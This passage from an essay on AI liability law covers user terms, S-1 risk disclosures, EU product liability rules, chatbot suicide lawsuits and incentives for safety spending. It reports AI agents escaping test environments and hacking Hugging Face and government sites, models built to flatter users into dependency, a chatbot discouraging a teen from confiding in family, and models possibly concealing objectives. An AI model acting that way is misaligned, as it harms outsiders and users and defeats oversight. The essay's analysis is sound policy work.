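Finance follows the same pattern. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Financial Services but says that the product gives information, not investment advice, and that users remain responsible for their decisions.

OpenAI has gone further in shifting responsibility to users for its agents. Since September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, its terms have made users liable for transactions made by these agents, which it calls dots. Users must set limits, review what the agent does and watch their accounts for errors. OpenAI also leaves customers with more of the risk from some other features it has released by excluding them from its copyright protection. These include experimental products and a tool that creates synthetic voices from a written description.

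Such clauses may lead some users to supervise their agents more closely, as aircraft owners took more care once they could no longer sue the manufacturer. But an agent can act faster than a person can review its work, and the developer usually knows more than the user about how it fails. A stranger harmed by an agent can still sue OpenAI.

Other companies can also refuse to deal with an agent. In October 2026 JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced that the bank was blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts because they were too risky for clients and the bank. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) gives Meta's Muse as an example. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that JPMorgan warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an outside agent their login details.

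The German bank Scalable Capital lets customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to their investment accounts, but the customer must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. Muse can view a user's balances and investments through the financial technology company Plaid and offer guidance. Restrictions like these limit how much money an agent can lose. A firm worried about liability would choose them, but a firm worried only about fraud probably would too.

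### What AI companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus, known as an S-1, that lists the main risks to its business. The Jerusalem Post notes that these disclosures help protect the company against later lawsuits and do not mean it expects each outcome. A company therefore has good reason to list even risks that have never influenced a product decision.

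Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Anthropic warns that autonomous systems could take harmful actions "at scale without human intervention", that its models might conceal their objectives, and that a catastrophe could cost more than the whole insurance industry could pay.

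The warning most relevant to product decisions is about agents. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes the possible legal exposure as vast and unknown. Anthropic's terms of service cap its liability at 12 months' fees, but according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, the company told investors it was uncertain how far its contracts would protect it if an agent caused harm while acting for a user.

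Yet the warnings that Nolan and these outlets quote are about dangers to the business, not products that Anthropic held back. Anthropic kept selling agents while describing their legal risk as unpredictable, which suggests that it expected revenue to outweigh claims or thought falling behind competitors would be worse. This does not rule out smaller effects, such as a later launch or a tighter limit on what an agent may do.

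SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok chatbot, is a clearer example of a company keeping a product it knows is legally risky. SpaceX listed Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode among its risks in a filing, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. The company also disclosed allegations that people had used its AI products to create non-consensual explicit images and sexualised content depicting children.

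OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) reports that SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, though it is unclear how much of this relates to Grok. Even the whole amount is only about 0.03 per cent of the $1.75 trillion valuation the company was reportedly seeking. Damages would have to be much larger, or come with other penalties, to determine whether a company of that size keeps a feature.

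Governments may have more influence here than damages awards do. SpaceX warned that inquiries into the images could make it lose access to some markets, and said this had already happened. Losing a country's customers directly reduces future revenue, whereas a damages award may come years later.

By mid-2026, OpenAI's plans for a stock-market listing had produced less public information, because the company filed confidentially and outsiders could not read its risk factors. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that within days of the filing, 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company's treatment of users, their data and children.

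### Europe's new product liability rules

American courts have not settled whether software is a product, but the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers it. Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026. According to ActuIA, a company counts as the manufacturer if it develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand. A manufacturer is strictly liable for defects, and no contract term can remove the victim's right to claim.

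The claimant still has to show a defect, damage and a causal link. To make this easier, the directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant presents a plausible case. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These provisions address the problem Ramakrishnan identified in American negligence cases, where the lab holds most of the evidence.

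The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data not used for work. The inclusion of psychological harm matters for companion chatbots, whose failures seldom injure anyone directly. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or losses suffered by businesses. A customer may therefore have a claim under it if an agent deletes their family photographs, but not if the agent sends their savings to a thief. This gives labs much the same reason as American law does to prefer a coding tool to a medical adviser.

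If a defective component makes the final product defective, the component's supplier is liable alongside the product's manufacturer. Software can be a component, as can a digital service that the product needs to work, so an AI model that another company's product uses through an API probably qualifies. The supplier is not liable if the defect came from the design of the final product. When two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either.

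The exemption for non-commercial open-source software protects the original developer, but not a company that builds the software into a commercial product. Supplying software for a price counts as a commercial activity, and supplying it in exchange for personal data usually does too.

It is less clear how the exemption applies to a large company that gives away model weights to attract customers to its other services. Courts may also have to decide whether weights count as open-source software when the licence restricts who may use them or for what purpose. A lab could not safely assume that publishing its weights would protect it from liability.

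### Who pays when a wrapper injures someone

Suppose a small European company sells, under its own brand, an app that calculates drug doses using another developer's AI model. A defect in the model produces a faulty answer that injures a patient. The patient is entitled to €1 million, but the company can pay only €200,000. Suppose also that if the model is open-weight, its developer qualifies for the exemption.

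| | Wrapper on an API | Wrapper on exempt open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper pays | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Model developer pays | €800,000 | €0 |
| Patient's uncompensated loss | €0 | €800,000 |

An indemnity like the one in OpenAI's 2025 agreement would entitle the API provider to recover its €800,000 from the wrapper, but the wrapper has no money left. The indemnity protects the provider least when its customer has little money. The outcome resembles Hay and Spier's proposal, except that here the provider pays only if the model itself was defective.

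If the wrapper can pay in full, however, the patient could collect the whole €1 million from it, whichever kind of model it used. If the wrapper had paid €50,000 in API fees over the past year and courts enforced the provider's cap, the wrapper could recover at most €50,000 from the provider. It could recover nothing from a developer of free weights. Choosing open weights over an API would therefore save the developer at most €50,000, compared with €800,000 if the wrapper could not pay in full.

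The model developer would owe nothing in either case if the defect came from the wrapper's own design, for example because the wrapper company had deleted an instruction telling the model to refer questions about children's doses to a pharmacist. It could be difficult to work out which company caused a wrong answer, since the answer may depend on the model's training, the wrapper's instructions and the records the wrapper supplied. Each company would have a reason to keep evidence pointing to the other. Any claim against the developer would also be weaker if the wrapper company had substantially modified the model.

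The American outcome is harder to predict. Even where strict product liability does not cover a free release, the patient could still sue the developer for negligence. An open-weight developer in the United States therefore lacks the clear exemption that the European directive offers, although a patient may struggle to prove that a developer who did not know about the app caused the injury.

These differences give an API provider a reason to check whether its customers have money or insurance, especially customers that sell to patients. They also suggest that liability would favour releasing open weights most when poorly funded companies use the model in dangerous settings. Both points are predictions, because no European court has yet applied the new rules to a wrapper.

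### The law that Europe withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Unlike the product liability rules, it could have helped businesses as well as individuals. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

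Debate over AI liability resumed after AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations in 2026. The Product Liability Directive largely doesn't cover these cases, because the victims were organisations and the developers were testing the systems, not selling them. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. In the parliamentary debate in October, the Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

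The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, already provides a full set of rules. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, has repeatedly said that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. But the disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. In an interview in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, lists the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

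Kokalari and Virkkunen are right that regulators can now act against unsafe testing. But the AI Act's fines go to the authorities, so a hacked company would still have to pay for its own repairs unless it won a claim under national law.

Whether liability covers testing as well as sales affects which capabilities labs develop. The Product Liability Directive applies once a company puts a product on the market, so a lab can avoid it by not selling a dangerous capability in Europe. A rule covering tests would make the lab pay for harm that occurs before any sale. The lab might then isolate its test systems better, run fewer tests, or stop training models to hack. Fewer tests could leave the released model less safe, so much would depend on whether the law rewarded careful testing or made labs pay for every accident regardless of how careful they were.

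### Does liability explain how labs release their models?

Several AI labs offer products for the most dangerous uses under their own brands. If liability largely determined their choices, they would leave those uses to other companies. OpenAI faces lawsuits over medical advice and users' deaths, yet it sells products for healthcare and finance and offers agents that can spend a user's money. Meta launched Muse in September 2026 with financial guidance as a prominent feature. SpaceX was still offering Grok's riskier modes when it warned investors about them.

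These examples count against a strong version of the liability explanation but are consistent with a weaker one. Liability did not keep OpenAI out of medicine, but it may have influenced who could buy ChatGPT for Healthcare and what they could do with it. The product puts a clinician between the model and the patient, and OpenAI does not allow its use on medical images. Nobody can observe which products these companies would have launched if they could not be sued.

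Revenue explains the choice between APIs and open weights more simply than legal risk does. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing products or train competing models. Publishing the weights would help competitors far more than the prohibited uses would, and would end Anthropic's control over access fees. Meta, by contrast, released its Llama models openly. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open releases did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models was not its business.

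Competition from China also pushed some firms towards openness. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, Altman told CNBC that the decision was partly motivated by the prospect of the world building mostly on Chinese open-source models. OpenAI's exposure to lawsuits had not obviously fallen, so the timing fits competition better than a change in the law, although a firm with several reasons for a release may cite the most flattering one.

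Among the other reasons a lab might keep its weights private, control over misuse is the hardest to separate from liability. An API provider can inspect how a customer uses the model, suspend its account and ask it to verify its identity. Anthropic reserves all of these powers in its terms. A lab gives up that control if it publishes the weights, so it would prefer an API whether it wanted to prevent cyberattacks or to avoid being sued for them.

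Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that liability cannot easily explain every restriction a lab places on its models. The company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic gave up business and entered a long court fight to keep its restrictions. Accepting the government's terms would probably have been safer if the company had mainly wanted to avoid legal trouble.

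The new European directive may allow a better test. It exempts some free releases but makes commercial API providers potentially liable for defective models, and it changes the law only in Europe. Companies already vary their releases by region. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer its multimodal Llama models in the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. After December 2026, researchers could compare how the same developer releases similar models inside and outside the EU.

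The comparison would have to account for the EU's AI Act and data protection law, which also differ from American rules and could cause a regional gap on their own. Medical and companion apps run by small companies would provide the most informative evidence, because the worked example implies that the exemption is worth the most there. If developers began to move those uses from APIs to freely released weights in Europe but not in the United States, revenue and Chinese competition would be poor explanations, since they affect both markets.

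## What changed in AI products after lawsuits

Contracts and release decisions are hard to link to liability because companies rarely explain them in full. Lawsuits have dates, so a researcher can list what a company changed after each one. The list can show a fast or unexpected change, but not what the company would have done without the lawsuit.

The two best-documented cases concern teenagers who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* ended in a settlement, while *Raine v. OpenAI* is still before a California court.

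### A year of changes at Character.AI

Character.AI's users talk to invented characters, which can act as friends or romantic partners. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which now employs the founders, in October 2024 after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that Character.AI failed to prevent him from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot and did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

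In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Futurism reports. She said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, but accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive it. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls that analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

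The judge also kept Google in the case, although Google did not run the app, because of its alleged role in helping to develop the technology, according to a news report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. Companies further up the AI supply chain therefore cannot count on getting out of a lawsuit early, a protection that suppliers of implant materials gained in 1998.

When the parties settled in January 2026, the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not immediately disclose the terms, so outsiders could not tell how much the families received or whether Character.AI promised to change its product.

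In the week Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would show a crisis-line message to users who mentioned self-harm, remind users that the characters were not real people, and notify them after an hour of use. In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers that was less likely to produce romantic or sensitive content. In March 2025, it began offering parents a weekly summary of their child's activity.

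The largest change came a year after Garcia's suit. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by November 25. Teenagers could still use the app for other things, such as making stories and videos.

### Faster changes at OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide with him for months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims included negligence, wrongful death, and strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. They later alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm before Adam died. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms by getting around the safeguards.

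No court has decided who is right. *Raine* is one of the twelve coordinated ChatGPT cases in California. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a software-based service, not a product, according to *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026). In August 2026 the judge was still choosing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

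OpenAI began changing ChatGPT before any court had ruled on the Raines' lawsuit. On the day they sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls, and it launched them on September 29, 34 days after the suit. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off some features, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of serious distress. OpenAI also began sending some sensitive conversations to slower models that reason before they answer.

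In October 2025 OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's main model with advice from mental health clinicians. Based on its own assessment, it reported that the new version gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer undesirable replies in conversations about subjects such as suicide and psychosis. This figure does not measure injuries to users. In January 2026 the company started estimating users' ages and applying its restrictions for teenagers to accounts that seemed to belong to minors.

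In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the coordinated cases, from ChatGPT. OpenAI said it was retiring the model because only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. Liability could explain why OpenAI withdrew the model from its own app but left it available to downstream firms, but so could a routine phase-out, since business customers often need more time to replace a model.

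These changes came quickly, whereas manufacturers in the medical device data held back new products until litigation ended. OpenAI had the same legal reason to be cautious, because California lets juries in strict liability cases hear about later improvements such as the parental controls.

OpenAI probably had stronger reasons to move quickly. It can change a chatbot in weeks, and everyone who uses ChatGPT gets the current version, so leaving a known flaw in place exposes OpenAI to new claims every day and makes it look reckless to a jury.

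### Age limits and safeguards

| Company and date | Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, October 2024 | Crisis messages, reminders and time notices | Safeguard |
| Character.AI, December 2024 | Separate model for teenagers | Removed some content for minors |
| Character.AI, March 2025 | Weekly summaries for parents | Safeguard |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Restricted who could use a feature |
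| OpenAI, September 2025 | Parental controls and alerts | Safeguard |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | New handling of users in distress | Safeguard |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | Age estimation | Restricted who could use some features |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | GPT-4o removed from ChatGPT | Withdrew a model from one product |

None of these changes shows either company giving up a capability altogether. Character.AI still offers companions to adults, and OpenAI's newer models can hold emotional conversations. This fits the expectation that liability affects which uses a lab supports before it affects which capabilities the lab develops.

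Although the product changes emphasize children, many of the people whose cases reached court are adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion that discusses eight of the coordinated cases. Five involve deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. Only two of the eight involve minors, and parental controls and age estimation would do nothing for the people in the other six. The changes relevant to adults are the new handling of distressed users and the withdrawal of GPT-4o.

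OpenAI also planned to loosen some restrictions for adults. In October 2025 Sam Altman said the company would allow erotica for users who had verified their age. OpenAI would have had reason to hesitate over that plan if it feared claims by emotionally dependent adults as much as claims by parents. Altman may have expected adults to have more trouble winning in court, or he may have been responding to political pressure that focused on children.

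### What else happened in those months

At the same time, politicians and regulators were pressing both companies. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. Five days later Megan Garcia (2025) and Adam Raine's father testified to a Senate committee. The same day, Altman announced OpenAI's plan to estimate users' ages.

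A California bill described giving children companion chatbots without adequate protections as a "reckless social experiment", according to the law firm Kelley Drye (2025). The governor vetoed it on October 13 and signed a narrower law, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. On October 28, two senators introduced a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors, and Character.AI announced its own ban the next day. Garcia had sued a year and a week before that announcement, so the federal bill looks like the more immediate trigger, although the company must have begun planning before the bill was introduced.

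OpenAI also needed the goodwill of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office was reviewing its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. In September 2025 Bonta said he felt "encouraged" by the company's response to the *Raine* suit, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI may have introduced parental controls mainly to reassure him, regardless of what it expected to pay the Raines.

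These causes are difficult to separate even in principle. Garcia's lawsuit brought her son's death to national attention and helped make her a prominent witness, so it may have changed Character.AI's product through pressure from Congress and the press rather than through the damages the company expected to pay. Because California's new law lets injured people sue over violations, its influence on companies is partly an effect of liability.

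Comparing AI companies that have been sued with those that have not would help, but it would probably understate the effect of litigation, because lawsuits can also change what unsued companies do. When plaintiffs sued one medical device maker, its competitors also introduced fewer products. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. It was not a main target of the suits over chatbot users' suicides, though it was preparing to defend its social media platforms at trial. Its decision could mean that the chatbot lawsuits made little difference, or that Meta saw what happened to Character.AI and acted before anyone sued.

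Companies that avoid lawsuits may also have been more cautious from the start. Anthropic, for example, limited its consumer chatbot to adults before Garcia sued, so it had no teenage users to exclude afterwards.

Looking at adults and minors separately would remove some of this confusion, because the new laws and the political pressure mostly concerned children, while the lawsuits against OpenAI involved both groups. Researchers could send the same test conversations to several chatbots every month from accounts registered to adults. Suppose unsafe replies fell from 20 to 8 per cent at companies facing suits over adult users, and from 20 to 15 per cent at other companies (these figures are invented). The extra drop of 7 percentage points would be better evidence that litigation had an effect than any change in teenagers' accounts. Researchers would have to collect the replies as they went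 along, because companies replace the models in their apps, and an older version on an API may lack the app's safeguards.

### What the newer suits ask for

Private plaintiffs mostly want damages, but state governments can ask courts to order changes to a product. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 for product liability, negligence and deceptive practices. It wants civil penalties and an order barring the company from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also asked the court to end what it called a public nuisance and to hold Altman personally liable.

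Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed in separate state courts, but they share lawyers and large parts of their complaints are identical. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse OpenAI of building dependency by making its models flatter users and imitate emotion. Some suits also allege that the company broke privacy laws when it collected children's data. Texas separately sued OpenAI and Altman that month, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

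Consumer protection laws generally let a state seek penalties and court orders without proving that the product caused a particular death. The states therefore avoid the hardest part of a case like *Raine*, and the main issue becomes what the company said about safety. The eight states cite OpenAI's age rating for its app, a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and guardrails that users can easily bypass. OpenAI could reduce its exposure to such claims by making ChatGPT safer or, at much lower cost, by promising less.

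New private suits arrived in the same week, including a proposed class action over children's data. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three others. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT led his son to suicide. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of use left them with psychosis. The claims across the three cases include negligence, product liability, manslaughter and deliberately encouraging suicide. The organisation expects all three to join the coordinated cases. Those cases had still not produced an answer for the families by December 1, KQED reports in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

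So far the courts have intervened on a much smaller scale. In the suit over the user accused of harassing his ex-girlfriend, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep his account locked for about three weeks. OpenAI had already suspended it, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). An order like this is easy to obey and leaves the product unchanged for everyone else. An order to stop ChatGPT from imitating emotion would affect every user and raise the free-speech questions that *Garcia* left open.

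### Harm before a product exists

These suits mainly concern what a model did for its users. Two newer suits concern harm during testing, the gap that divided Europe's politicians. In the summer of 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance. Iowa's October suit has a separate count over agent testing.

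The four advocacy groups that sued five AI companies in the same month rely on the same unfair competition law as California but make a more radical argument. California objects to how OpenAI ran its tests, so a lab could answer the complaint by containing and monitoring its agents properly, and then continue. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups allege that no reliable method of controlling these systems exists and that the companies "must be stopped". If a court accepted that, better containment would not be enough, and the labs might have to stop training some models. Unlike California, the groups must also show that they themselves lost money or property, because they are private plaintiffs.

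The penalties alone might not deter a large lab. California is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians whom OpenAI had misled about its safeguards, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up improper gains and change how it works. Neither suit would compensate Hugging Face for its losses.

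Liability for testing would affect different projects from the ones most affected by injury claims. A medical chatbot cannot give a patient a bad drug schedule until someone uses it, so training it puts few outsiders at risk. An agent that learns to operate computers may act on real systems while it is still learning. Liability for testing would therefore reduce a coding tool's legal advantage over a medical chatbot if the coding tool were an agent.

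To compare the possible rules, suppose a new hacking capability is worth $18 million to a lab that would use it to find security flaws. With weak containment, testing it causes $40 million of expected harm to outsiders. Strong containment costs $15 million and reduces the expected harm to $5 million.

| Rule for harm during testing | Containment | Lab's gain if it trains the capability | Does the lab train it? |
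|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Weak | $18 million | Yes |
| Negligence, with strong containment as reasonable care | Strong | $3 million | Yes |
| Strict liability | Strong | −$2 million | No |

Either form of liability would make the lab contain its agents properly if it went ahead. Strict liability would also stop it from training a capability if the risk left after containment exceeds what the lab can gain. That is the right result if nobody else benefits. But if the capability would also save other companies $10 million by finding flaws in their software, strict liability would block a project that is worthwhile for society.

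California also complains that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models during experiments. A lab has good reason to do this in some tests, because it needs to know what a model could do if a user got past the safeguards. A court order that required safeguards in every test might prevent some escapes but keep the lab from discovering its model's most dangerous abilities. An order to isolate the test system from the internet would avoid that problem, though agents may behave differently in an artificial network.

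The clearest change in OpenAI's research so far came before California sued. OpenAI halted development of its models in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, and paused training again on September 25, hours after disclosing further incidents involving government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The second pause lasted six days. On the day it ended, OpenAI began rolling out dots, the agents that can spend a user's money.

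Bonta's lawsuit cannot have caused either pause, since he filed it more than six weeks after the second one ended. OpenAI may still have had legal risk in mind, because Bonta had announced a formal investigation in August, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But lawmakers and technical experts were also urging the labs to slow down, and OpenAI had its own reason to regain control of the agents because, according to California, they had also broken into its internal systems.

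## How liability affects what labs spend on safety

A pause in training is a form of safety spending, because the lab gives up time and revenue to reduce a risk. Liability can increase safety spending, reduce it, or shift it from preventing one danger to preventing another.

Labs spend more on preventing harms that courts are likely to make them pay for. A lab that expects to lose lawsuits over bad drug schedules saves money by preventing such schedules. In the medical device data, devices introduced after litigation had fewer reported injuries, which fits this pattern, but doctors may simply have used those devices less.

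Labs spend less on safety if liability claims take away the profit that makes safety work worthwhile. In Tsoy's model, this happens when a provider has to pay for accidents that no training could have prevented. A delayed launch can have a similar effect, because the lab then has fewer sales to recover the cost of that work.

Liability also draws safety spending towards harms that are easy to sue over. Parents whose son died after months of conversations with a chatbot have the transcripts and know which company to sue. If a model makes a pandemic slightly more likely, nobody can sue over the extra risk, and the victims of an actual pandemic might never trace it to the model. Chen and Hua reached a similar conclusion about research that reduces only catastrophic risk, because such research saves society far more than it saves the lab.

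Suppose a lab spends $40 million a year on preventing harmful advice and $60 million on preventing catastrophes. After a series of lawsuits, it reassigns some of its most experienced researchers, and the figures become $90 million and $45 million. Total safety spending has risen by 35 per cent, but spending on preventing catastrophes has fallen by a quarter. Labs do not publish safety budgets divided this way, so nobody has measured which effect is largest.

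### Disasters that cost more than the lab is worth

Suppose a new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected cost to society is $5 billion. A lab worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected cost is only $1 billion, a mismatch known as the judgment-proof problem.

A safety programme that halved the risk would save society $2.5 billion but the lab only $0.5 billion, so the lab would turn it down if it cost $1 billion. The lab would gain nothing from a measure that limited the damage to $200 billion, because paying that much would still bankrupt it.

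Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability because, under negligence, a lab that takes reasonable care can survive the disaster. In his example, a lab worth $5 billion chooses among three safety programmes and could cause a disaster costing $200 billion. The table shows the lab's total expected cost for each choice in millions of dollars, including the cost of the programme and the possible loss of the company.

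| Programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Strict liability | Negligence, if "advanced" is reasonable care | Negligence, if only "comprehensive" is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the lab would choose the basic programme. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced one if courts accepted that as reasonable care. But society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the lab would choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the lab a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger programmes, but on his figures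 the incentive is large enough only for the advanced one.

He also points out that under negligence, a lab's lawyers can argue for better testing because it might protect the company in court. They can't make that argument if the company has to pay however careful it was.

Liability can even make a lab in trouble more reckless. Suppose the $100 billion lab has already caused $150 billion of harm and is waiting for the trial. If it expects to lose everything, further claims cost it nothing, while a risky new model might earn enough to save it. Ramakrishnan warns that such a lab could race even faster towards more powerful AI.

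### Charging labs for near misses

Law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to make AI labs pay part of the damages for a disaster before it happens. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, he proposes strict liability for advanced AI and a new use of punitive damages, which courts normally award to punish egregious conduct. Weil would also allow them after a near miss, a smaller accident that shows the lab was running a catastrophic risk, even if the lab's conduct was not egregious.

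Suppose the $100 billion lab also has a 20 per cent chance of a near miss, such as an AI agent that spreads through a hospital network and does $100 million of damage before engineers stop it. The lab's expected liability for the catastrophe is $4 billion less than the expected harm. Punitive damages of $20 billion after a near miss would make up the difference, because 20 per cent of $20 billion is $4 billion. A programme that halved the chance of each event would then save the lab about $2.5 billion, the same amount it would save society.

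Weil would also require labs to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models, so that they could pay larger awards.

The main difficulty is that the jury has to estimate a risk that nobody has measured. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the same method would raise the award from $20 billion to $200 billion, twice what the lab is worth. At 0.1 per cent, the award would be $2 billion. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional, and $20 billion is 200 times the damage to the hospital.

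A lab might also learn to avoid near misses without preventing catastrophes. A monitoring tool that stopped half of the hospital-type accidents but did nothing about the larger risk would save the lab $2 billion in punitive damages while preventing only $10 million of harm. Weil proposes basing the award on how much the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. This is the right principle, but the jury would have to estimate that reduction too. A lab that could lose $20 billion over a near miss would also have a strong reason to hide it.

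Weil prefers strict liability partly because he thinks a lab that took every known precaution and was still surprised by its model cannot be held liable for negligence. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because courts can find that releasing a product was itself careless, as Pennsylvania's highest court recognised in 2014 for drugs too harmful for anyone to take. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A lab that argued this would invite punitive damages by admitting that it released a system it could not control.

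Ramakrishnan's reply is convincing when a lab knows that a serious risk remains. It is weaker when the lab has no idea what might go wrong, because a jury would then have to decide how much unknown risk is unreasonable.

### When insurance makes labs safer

Compulsory insurance is another way to make a lab pay in advance. If the lab had to buy cover for the $400 billion it could not pay itself, a fair premium would be $4 billion, before the insurer's own costs. If a safety programme halved the risk and the insurer could verify this, the premium would fall to $2 billion. Without that verification, the premium would stay at $4 billion, and the programme would again save the lab only $0.5 billion.

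Insurance can also reduce safety, because a firm has less reason to prevent accidents that its insurer will pay for, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout examines when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh this effect. Insurers can charge careless customers more, leave them to pay part of each loss, inspect them, or refuse to cover firms that ignore a safety code. Some pay for safety research or lobby for stricter regulation. But others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

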